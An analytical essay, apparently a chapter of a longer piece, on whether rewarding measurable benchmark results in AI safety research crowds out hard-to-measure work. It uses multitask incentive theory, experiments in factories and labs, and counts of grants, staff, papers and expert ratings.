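Imagine a researcher, Dana, whose employer wants her to raise a benchmark score and also to look for dangers that the benchmark misses. The employer can see the score but has no way to measure how well she looks for dangers. Her pay can therefore depend only on the score:

pay = fixed wage + reward rate × score

The score rises with the effort she puts into it, but luck also affects it. How tired she gets depends on her total effort, not on how she divides it. She enjoys working up to, say, 10 units of effort a week. Beyond that, each unit is more of a burden than the one before.

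If the reward rate is zero, Dana works 10 units, because she is happy to do that much. She doesn't mind how she divides them, so when her employer asks for an even split, she puts 5 into each task.

Now the employer starts paying for the benchmark score. Looking for dangers is just as tiring as working on the benchmark but earns nothing, so Dana moves all her effort to the benchmark. She also works longer, perhaps 12 units of effort, and stops when the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra burden. A higher rate would make her work longer still, but even a tiny one ends her work on the unmeasured task.

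An employer who needs some of both kinds of work therefore does best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose customer can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume the job is worthless if he neglects these completely. The result holds even when luck doesn't affect the measurement, so Dana would still ignore the dangers her benchmark leaves out even if it measured everything else perfectly.

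The result depends on Dana being willing to do some work without a reward. If she did nothing for a fixed wage, her employer would have to choose between one-sided work and no work. It also depends on effort being interchangeable, so that an hour on one task makes the next hour equally harder whichever task she spends it on. Doing one task can instead make the other easier. After months of working on a benchmark, Dana might find it easier to see what the benchmark misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer then has more reason to reward the score.

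In many jobs, each extra unit of measured effort probably displaces only part of a unit of unmeasured effort. If the score is exact and Dana still does some of both kinds of work, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

best reward rate = value of one more unit of measured effort − (value of one more unit of unmeasured effort × units displaced)

If a unit of measured effort is worth 3 and a unit of unmeasured effort is worth 2, the best reward rate is 2 when each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and zero when it displaces one and a half units.

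### When the shift does harm

Dana's employer loses by rewarding the score only if the neglected work was worth more than the extra effort. That depends on how the two kinds of work combine. Each might need the other, so that their joint value is the square root of the product of measured and unmeasured effort, or they might add up, unit for unit.

| Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value if each needs the other | Value if they add up |
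|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The first row shows Dana on a fixed wage. In the others, a reward has raised her total effort to 12. When each kind of work needs the other, splitting that effort 9 and 3 gives a slightly better result than the fixed wage did, because the extra effort makes up for the imbalance. If she splits it 11 and 1, a third of the value is lost. She breaks even at about 9.3 and 2.7. If the two kinds of work simply add up, the shift does no harm unless the unmeasured work is worth much more per unit.

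Critics of measurement in AI safety therefore have to show that rewarding measured results draws a lot of effort away from unmeasured work, and that measured work loses much of its value without it. The second claim is more plausible for some projects than for others. A test that reveals a dangerous biological capability prevents nothing unless somebody with authority acts on the result, so its value depends on working institutions. But a filter that blocks weapons instructions does some good even in a country with an ineffective regulator.

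A falling share of unmeasured work doesn't show that rewards have made a field worse either, because rewards may attract new people and money. Suppose a field grows from 10 units of effort, split evenly, to 20 units, with 16 measured and 4 unmeasured. The unmeasured share drops from 50% to 20%. If each kind of work needs the other, so that the value of the work is the geometric mean of the two amounts, that value still rises from 5 to 8. An even split of the 20 units would have been worth 10, so critics could fairly call the uneven split a missed opportunity, even though the field is better off than before.

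Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work between people. In their model, an employer puts the most easily measured tasks into one job with strong rewards and the rest into another with weaker rewards, even if the two workers are equally able. A funder could do the same by paying the jailbreak team for results and giving the regulator's advisers a salary. Nobody would then have to neglect one task for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerate an employer's freedom to separate tasks, since the person who makes a product controls both how quickly and how carefully it is made. Similarly, Dana may be the only person who knows her benchmark well enough to see what it misses.

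Their employer also assigns people to jobs, whereas AI safety researchers choose their own. If the measured jobs carry large rewards, talented people may apply for those and leave the salaried ones to others. *Bonus Culture*, by Bénabou and Tirole, describes a related problem in a theoretical model, where competition for talent drives up performance pay and shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. An AI company might see this damage and still be unable to cut its bonuses alone without losing staff to rivals. In the model, a cap on bonuses can help.

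### Evidence from other workplaces

The best evidence for the multitask model comes from factory work. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The researchers offered workers a bonus for quantity worth about 40% of base pay. Managers inspected items only lightly and couldn't tell who had made a faulty one, but the researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item. With the bonus, workers produced about 16% more per hour, but their defect rate rose by 72%.

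Almost all the harm occurred among workers usually paid a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and whose defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already paid per item produced only about 4% more, and their defect rate didn't rise significantly. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already near their limit. AI safety researchers who have competed for years over papers and benchmark gains may be near theirs too. If so, another benchmark prize would change little. A first metric could matter much more in a field that has never had one, such as advice to regulators.

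The earlier studies that Hong and colleagues review found weaker effects or none. In Kenya and India, paying teachers for results improved the rewarded outcomes without harming the others that researchers measured, so the opponents' fears in the original dispute didn't come true there. Hong and colleagues suspect that many of these studies found little because employers could see the unrewarded work. A study of an economics journal supports this explanation. When the journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they became much faster. Their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

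This distinction matters for AI safety because work that is hard to score can still be easy for colleagues to see. Other philosophers will probably criticize a careless philosophical argument. Fewer people with relevant knowledge see what a regulator's adviser does, and the funder may never hear from any of them. If Hong and colleagues are right, rewarding measured results should do the least damage to unscored work that experts read, and the most to work that only the people present see.

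Universities are closer to AI safety than factories are. De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, used a natural experiment to study professors who faced stronger incentives to do research. The professors moved effort from teaching to research, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. But the tighter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave, and they tended to be weaker teachers too, so their departure made up for some of the lost teaching effort. AI safety would benefit in the same way only if people with poor measured results were also poor at unmeasured work. Wentworth's fictional Alice is a counterexample, because she leaves her problem just as she has begun to understand it.

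There is also evidence that researchers shift their effort between kinds of work less easily than Dana does. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Even a slight change of topic requires substantial funding. A modest prize is therefore unlikely to move many agent theorists to jailbreak tests. Rewards probably have more influence on newcomers, who haven't yet spent years learning one specialty.

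### Five mountains

Even without a bonus, measured results can also attract people by showing them where a decent return is available. The working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) studies this possibility with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and records of genetics research.

In their model, several people choose among projects whose value may be low, medium or high. They choose one at a time and can see which projects others have already picked. Once everyone has chosen, they all learn what the chosen projects were worth and choose again. Each person earns the total value of their two choices, and any number of people can earn the full value of the same project.

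One of their numerical examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows at the start what any project is worth, each person tries a different one, then they all move to the best. Each can expect to earn about 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who picks it twice earns 12 for certain. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 from it and 7.8 in the second period, because there is a 20% chance that it is worth 15, and otherwise they can switch to the project worth 6. The total is 11.4, so a person who cares only about their own earnings picks the project worth 6. Everyone reasons the same way, so nobody explores and each person earns 12 instead of 14.6.

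Accurate information can leave the whole group worse off, even though nobody in this example makes a mistake, because of what economists call free-riding. A lone explorer would give up 0.6, but her discovery would be worth an average of 1.8 to each of the other four, or 7.2 in total, so everyone would like somebody else to explore.

The effect occurs only if breakthroughs are uncommon but not extremely rare. If they were common, people would look for them out of self-interest. If only 2% of projects were worth 15 and 88% were worth nothing, a group without information could expect about 4.6 each, so learning about the project worth 6 would help a lot. Someone who thinks AI safety has almost no chance of a theoretical breakthrough can therefore accept the model and still send everyone to the project known to be decent.

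Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in a preregistered online experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics in December 2024. The 180 participants, recruited from the centre's pool of students, played 20 rounds each in groups of five. In every round they searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The gems' values varied between rounds, but were typically 1 for a topaz, 6 for a ruby and 11 for a diamond. Participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, plus a participation fee and their earnings from a separate task that measured their attitude to risk.

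In some rounds the players began with no information. In others, the researchers revealed the gem in one mountain before anyone chose. The main results come from 480 rounds in which players could share a gem without reducing its value:

| Gem revealed at the start | Unmapped mountains explored | Diamond found, when there was one | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
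| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Revealing a diamond helped a lot, since players could all go straight to it. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference. Only revealing a ruby did harm. After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that it lowered the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points and group earnings by about 5%. Earnings fell little because a ruby is fairly valuable, so players who took it gave up little. If a diamond had been worth 100 times as much, missing it would have reduced earnings far more, though more people would also have been tempted to explore.

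Players explored more than the model predicts. If they had all been purely self-interested and indifferent to risk, they would never have found a diamond after seeing a ruby, but they found the diamond in nearly half of the rounds that had one. The players who disliked risk most were the most likely to take the ruby.

Revealing a ruby raised a group's earnings by about €4.80 in the first period, then lowered them by about €8 in the second. This timing is especially relevant to funders, because anyone who judged the information by its early results would have concluded that it was helping.

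Competition weakened the effect. In one set of rounds, only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, so later players had to look elsewhere. A revealed ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points, but it no longer affected group earnings, and the evidence that it reduced discoveries was weak. When only the first player could earn anything, the ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

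### The same pattern in genetics

A game with five mountains is much simpler than research, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked at the search for genes that cause disease. For example, in 1982 scientists found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare disorder that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. The link attracted attention for years, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a rare inherited bowel disorder, found nothing promising. Scientists searched more widely and identified the cause in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

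To see whether this happens more generally, the researchers compiled records on 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and counted the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium finds. They then compared diseases whose best gene known by 2000 was a medium find with diseases that had only weak candidates.

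Diseases with a medium find were less likely to have a breakthrough, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Hoelzemann and colleagues report 16 percentage points in their abstract and 10.5 in their main regression table. They also followed diseases over time and found that scientists explored 24% fewer new genes each year after the first medium find. As in the laboratory, competition seemed to help. The gap in breakthroughs was about 17 points for the diseases with the fewest research leaders and close to zero for those with the most.

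A medium find might also mean that a disease has no better gene to discover, in which case scientists would be right to stop looking. The researchers tried to rule this out by using the fact that human genes with a close counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be medium ones, which makes an early medium find more likely. This method gives a gap of 60 percentage points, but the figure isn't comparable with the others because it compares diseases with a medium find to all other diseases, including those that already had a breakthrough. The method also may not fully rule out the other explanation, since a disease whose convenient genes are mostly medium may have fewer excellent genes to find.

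A simpler and more persuasive check is to compare only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, since these certainly had something to find. Among them, the breakthrough still took longer if scientists had started with a medium find. The genetics results therefore support the laboratory findings on the direction of the effect but don't establish its size.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Players in the experiment were told what a project was worth, whereas a benchmark shows only whether a project is making progress. A misleading score, such as the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, can keep people on a project with little value, so it could do more harm than anything in the experiment. A good proxy task can lead people to leave such a project, as the DeepMind team's comparison with simple probes did.

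The players also learned what was in a mountain once somebody had explored it, whereas nobody gets such an answer about three years of advice to a regulator. In the numerical example, people who never found out what their projects were worth would gain nothing from spreading out. They could expect 3.6 in each period, or 7.2 in total, compared with 12 from the project known to be worth 6 in each period. As with a trial of an unproven programme, exploring is worthwhile only if people can eventually tell what they have found.

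Safety researchers also differ from the players in their motives. Many chose the field to prevent a disaster, and someone who counted other people's gains as her own would give up 0.6 so that they could have 7.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a worker who fully shares her employer's goals needs no reward. Even a small sign of appreciation can matter. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%.

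But good motives help only people who are free to act on them. If Dana needs a better score to renew her grant, caring about her unmeasured work won't protect it, because without the grant she will have to stop altogether. Good motives also don't help researchers who sincerely but wrongly believe that the benchmark is the most important thing to work on, and a whole field could make that mistake.

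Funders can avoid much of the problem by paying researchers a steady income instead of paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a publication may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A researcher whose grant depends on a result every six months is in the freelancer's position, while one with a five-year fellowship is in the reporter's. The fellow can spend two years on an idea and find nothing without losing her income. The funder still has to choose the fellows, and may do so by reading their publication lists. Young researchers would then pursue measurable results to win a fellowship and turn to other work only afterwards. That would still be an improvement, since each fellow would have several years for the other work.

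Competition for credit may also spread researchers out. Everyone benefits from a safer model, but the fiftieth paper on a benchmark gets less recognition than the first. Funders who prefer neglected problems strengthen this effect. Hard-to-score work may not benefit much, however, because researchers who find one benchmark too crowded can move to another.

### What a direct test would look like

None of this evidence comes from AI safety. Counting grants or papers in the field wouldn't show whether rewarding measured results reduces unmeasured work, because people might do mostly measured work simply because they find it more interesting or more useful.

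A group of funders could test whether rewarding measured results reduces unmeasured work by randomly dividing researchers who do both kinds. Half would receive a grant whose renewal after six months depended on a benchmark or a count of papers. The others would receive the same amount of money with renewal guaranteed for two years. Everyone would record each week how they spent their time. Experts who didn't know which grant a researcher had would later judge all of the work, including the parts that had no score.

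The funders would have to follow people who left the field, or they would miss anyone like Alice. They should also measure total effort, because in the worked example a smaller share of unmeasured work accompanies a better result. And they would need to judge whether the two kinds of work depend on each other. They could ask whether anyone had used a measured result, such as an evaluation, in a decision, and whether that decision had depended on someone else's unmeasured work.

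Such a trial would need more people than most AI safety funders support. If the share of time researchers spend on unmeasured work typically varies by about 20 percentage points from person to person, a trial with 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. The Corrigibility Research Fund chose eight projects in its first round, so several funders would have to pool their applicants.

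A second test would separate the effect of information from the effect of pay. An organisation planning to release benchmarks for 20 research topics could release ten, chosen at random, a year before the rest, without offering a reward for any of them. Researchers could then compare how many people entered each topic and where they came from. People from outside AI safety would add to the field's total effort. If most of the entrants came from agent theory or policy work, the benchmarks would be drawing effort away from unmeasured work, as critics suspect.

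## Where AI safety money, people and papers have gone

Funders haven't run trials like these, so critics of measurement have to rely on the field's record. If rewards draw people towards measurable work, that work should have a large share of the money, staff and papers. A small share would make the critics' case hard to believe, though a large one wouldn't settle the argument.

### The 2024 grant count

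Critics point to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which in October 2024 sorted the grants in the public database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder. The database showed $28 million for technical AI safety that year, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million or so went to all other technical work, from interpretability to the training of new researchers.

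The author spent only a few hours on the count, classified most grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors. The count also left out policy grants, so the 68% doesn't measure how technical work compares with institutional work.

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals to build benchmarks. A call like this concentrates grants in one year, and the next one may have a different subject. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later call, which closed in April 2025 and offered $40 million across 21 research areas, including experiments on whether models only pretend to share their developers' aims.

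The share was also high because other grants had shrunk. Excluding evaluations, the count puts technical safety grants at $62 million in 2022, $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024, a fall of about 83% in two years. If the other grants had stayed at their 2023 level, the same $19 million would have been 30% of the total. The count can't show whether evaluations took money from other work or the other grants fell for unrelated reasons.

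One critic worried that evaluations would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems emerge, but would neither stop anyone from building them nor make anyone act. Unlike most critics of measurement, this critic objected that evaluations are too indirect. On this view, an equally indirect project with no score would be no better.

The $28 million was also a small part of what the funder spent. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That category is broader than the one in the count, and it includes grants from the last months of the year. Evaluations received about 11% of the $168 million if none of the uncounted money went to them, and 68% if they received the same share of the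 uncounted money as of the counted money.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in this broad category to $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, and by September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The money in the 2024 count is less than 3% of that $1 billion.

The public database has not kept up with Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. Manifund's digest of funders, updated on 1 November 2026, counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, less than the funder says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. For 2026 it counts 75 grants worth $240.6 million. Three large 2026 grants are missing: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research; and $10 million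 for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together they are worth about as much as the 75 listed grants, so repeating the 2024 count today could easily give the wrong shares.

The missing grants don't look like a rush towards benchmarks. The grant to Resolution, the funder's largest ever for AI safety, is for alignment research, not for testing models. This may not reassure Wentworth, because Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent debate, the method that Wentworth assigns to Bob. But Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and plans to expand its benchmarking, among other things.

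Haste may influence these choices as much as measurement does. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. According to a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, or roughly $600,000 a week. Someone deciding that quickly needs a shortcut, which could be a benchmark score or the applicant's reputation. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Relying on reputation might also help a regulator's adviser with a long record, but an unknown adviser might do worse than an unknown engineer with good benchmark results.

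Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving will provide a little over half of the 2026 giving from 13 funders, though its estimates are rough and count some money twice. The field's balance therefore depends heavily on one organisation's judgement. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes second with an expected $250 million. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber defence, model safety and AI's effects on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to measurable work.

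The 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund is better evidence against a general pull towards measurable work. Besides its main track, the fund had two smaller ones, each with three evaluators and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom Track was for finding ways to prevent concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen people's freedom, and the Fairness Track was for finding ways to help disempowered people.

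| | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Simulated evaluator | No estimate | $10.40 million |

The Freedom Track received $31.22 million, almost half of the total, and neither freedom nor the concentration of authority has an agreed unit of measurement. However, evaluators in every track could recommend any eligible application, so some of that money may have gone to technical projects. The round had a second donor for the first time. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving, contributed $29.03 million, which helps to explain why the total was more than twice the fund's highest estimate, but not why so much of it went through one track.

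Other funders specialise in institutional work. The Astralis Foundation supports international cooperation in Asia and AI governance in Europe, among other things, and planned to raise about $100 million in 2026.

The British government has funded both technical and institutional projects. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, it promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). The programme invited technical solutions as well as guidelines, monitoring and new methods of governance. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the first projects, which received up to £200,000 each. One is developing ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Others study AI risk training for union members and the use of AI in local government. More than 300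 groups applied, and over 150 outside reviewers helped choose among them, so the selection was competitive even without a benchmark.

The institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from AI companies, charities and others, has over £27 million, about three times as much. This gap fits the complaint that technical work gets more money than institutional work. It is weaker evidence that funders prefer measurable work, since some alignment research is as hard to score as a study of local government.

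### People

Staff numbers support the critics less than the 2024 grants do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. At face value, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold.

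Part of this growth comes from better counting. The 2025 lists include organisations that the earlier estimate missed, and one reader calculated from past revisions that the new count could still be too low by 50% to 100%. The post's fitted trends since 2010 show annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But these trends assume that each organisation has always been its present size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Another reader thought governance had grown more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. The non-technical side probably did grow faster, but how much faster is very uncertain.

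The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. These estimates leave out several Chinese groups and many people who do safety research at universities or companies without calling it that. Readers were surprised to see only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. Some non-technical entries are probably too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks of very advanced AI. Correcting the omissions and the overcounts would widen the technical side's lead.

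Governments also account for much of the growth on the non-technical side. The European AI Office has 50 people on the list, the UK AI Security Institute has 25 in governance, and its American counterpart has 10. All three were founded in 2023 or 2024, and together they employ about a sixth of the non-technical staff. Their growth shows that governments wanted institutional work, but it is weak evidence about whether charitable funders reward it.

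Technical work isn't always measurable, so the individual entries are more helpful than the totals. Organisations that specialise in evaluations have about 100 technical staff, or one in six, while those that specialise in interpretability have about 120 and those that specialise in agent theory have eight. The list puts each organisation in a single category, so everyone at Anthropic counts as an interpretability researcher, and it probably misses theorists who work alone. Even so, this result fits Wentworth's account of the field best.

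The list doesn't show that funding caused the shortage. It includes ten people who worked on agent theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until that work closed in 2024, so the loss of one group more than halved the specialty. If those researchers stopped because they had given up on the problem, as one of Wentworth's readers suggested, a longer grant wouldn't have kept them working on it.

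The list partly supports the complaint by the former director of the Center for AI Policy that funders neglect advocates. Advocacy groups employ about 80 of the 490 people in the non-technical entries. Organisations that mainly do research employ about twice as many, and most of the rest work in governance.

### Papers

AI companies don't depend on grants, so their publications show which safety research gets done under different pressures. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collects 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to one area and considers whether work in that area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

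| Area | Share of papers | Some of the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% | Makes models much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical staff, may lead to better models |
| Robustness | 13% | Allows use in high-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% | May make AI agents less useful |
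| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Companies unlikely to have much more reason to do it |

Evaluations made up only about a ninth of the papers, compared with two thirds of the money in the 2024 grant count. The largest area had the clearest commercial benefit. RLHF began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much better at doing what users wanted. Research on power-seeking can make products less useful, because an agent that avoids acquiring resources may be worse at long, complicated tasks. For companies, commercial usefulness explains the pattern at least as well as measurability does.

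Commercial benefit and measurability are hard to separate, because companies can usually track a commercial benefit with a number. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the kinds of human feedback that were ready to use and neglect more speculative ones, such as debate, because the first would produce benefits sooner and more reliably. This resembles the pull toward measurable work that critics attribute to funders, except that it comes from customers.

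Delaney and colleagues also give a reason to fund evaluations that is unrelated to how easy they are to score. A company that designs its own safety tests may make them too easy, and an outside tester may do the same to win the company's business. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists might need to support evaluations even if companies were doing many of them. Open Philanthropy may have made its grants for the same reason.

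The study used papers as a record of work, which can mislead even when the record is accurate. Companies may keep robustness research secret because publishing it would help attackers, so the 13% is probably too low. Papers also take different amounts of effort. If two areas employ the same number of people, but a paper takes four months in one and two years in the other, the first will produce six times as many papers. A reader who treats papers as a measure of effort will then wrongly conclude that the second is badly neglected.

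When papers become a goal, Goodhart's law applies to them too. A researcher who needs a longer publication list can split one study into three papers, or choose a topic that will produce a paper before the next job application.

Recent submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where Delaney and colleagues found some of their papers, show how quickly a record of papers can change. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and attributed the increase partly to AI tools. Since 1 October, arXiv has temporarily limited each author to two new submissions a month while its staff improve moderation. Total submissions still rose to a new high of 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

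These totals cover every subject on the server. They affect how to interpret paper counts, because a safety topic whose output rose by 60% over those two years would seem to be growing fast even though its share of all submissions would have fallen by almost a fifth. The totals don't show how many authors are chasing publications.

### What specialists consider promising

Funders may have supported evaluations because people who know the field recommend them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about 105 technical research areas. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew well. One was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over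 two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The researchers called the first importance and the second tractability, and multiplied the average scores:

promise = importance × tractability

The first four areas below had the highest scores. The other two did much worse, although respondents considered them important.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
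| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

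Six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These involve security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, or a deep understanding of how models work. One of the eight is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice abandons.

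On this evidence, Open Philanthropy could have chosen its 2024 grants by following expert opinion. The survey came too late to influence them, but O'Brien and colleagues note that an earlier survey, from 2023, had already found dangerous-capability evaluations among the most promising directions. They also thought such evaluations were still underfunded relative to their importance.

However, the survey's tractability ranking is biased toward measurable work, because its definition of tractability includes the word "measurable". A specialist who expected $10 million to bring real progress that nobody could measure would have had to disagree with the statement. This could have lowered the scores of areas where progress is hard to demonstrate. It can't fully explain why evaluations scored well, since they also did well on the question about importance, which had no such wording.

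The scores also rest on very few people. The researchers invited 515 specialists, and 53 responded. The researchers dropped 29 areas from the ranking because too few people rated them. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third place. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own. This would affect the ranking less if specialists in every area were equally biased, and those who rated eliciting latent knowledge were fairly modest about what $10 million could achieve.

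O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance, so their ranking can't help a funder choose between jailbreak research and advice to regulators. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* covers only AI security but includes institutional work. It summarises a paper that the security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and ways to respond to incidents. The most important ones tended to need large partnerships between AI companies and governments, or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out.

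A funder who followed the cost-effectiveness list would start with shared tools and protocols, and could show many of them as results within a year or two. A funder who followed the importance list would pay for partnerships between companies and governments, which take slow negotiation. Starting with the tools and protocols doesn't have to reflect a bias towards visible results, since cheap foundations may well be the right place to begin. But the partnerships, like Broi's systemic projects, may need a critical mass of support.

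Experts also see some of the greatest dangers in areas that technical work can't resolve alone. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they predicted that the most severe risks would come from dangerous capabilities, weaponization and competitive dynamics. An evaluation can detect a dangerous capability, but slowing a race between companies takes rules or agreements. A severe risk isn't necessarily tractable, though, so the finding doesn't show that money spent on such agreements would achieve much.

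To tell whether funders follow expert judgement or prefer measurable work, someone would have to compare funding for areas that specialists rate as equally promising but that differ in how easy they are to measure. In O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, quantifying cyber threats scored 18.06 and managing conflicts between different values scored 18.00. If funders gave the first ten times as much as the second, expert opinion wouldn't explain the gap. Public grant records are too incomplete for a reliable comparison across the field.

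Multi-agent safety, which studies the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, is a partial test of the pull toward measurable work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it for their collection and doubted that companies would ever have much reason to pursue it. Respondents to the 2025 survey then ranked every multi-agent area in the top 30. Manifund reports that in 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on the subject. In this case money followed expert opinion into a neglected area, though one of the highest-ranked topics within it was better metrics.

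The eight areas that seemed intractable are a harder test, because funders can now spend more than the survey's limit of $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for security infrastructure, and Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million for a single organisation. Yet in January 2026 *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* estimated that only 40 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff were working to advance AI infrastructure security against existential risk. If that number stays low while budgets pass $1 billion a year, a lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the shortage of staff.

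## Do safety scores track safety?

Working to raise safety scores does the field little harm, however much money and staff it takes, as long as the scores rise only when AI systems become safer. If scores can also rise for other reasons, some of that effort is wasted, and a company may release a dangerous model because it scored well.

### Scores that rise with general capability

A bigger model trained on more text usually does better at almost everything, including many tests labeled as safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The term means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, which people can do without meaning to mislead anyone.

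The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, they found the weighted sum of results that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so this single number, which they called the capabilities score, summarized most of what the 12 benchmarks measured. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

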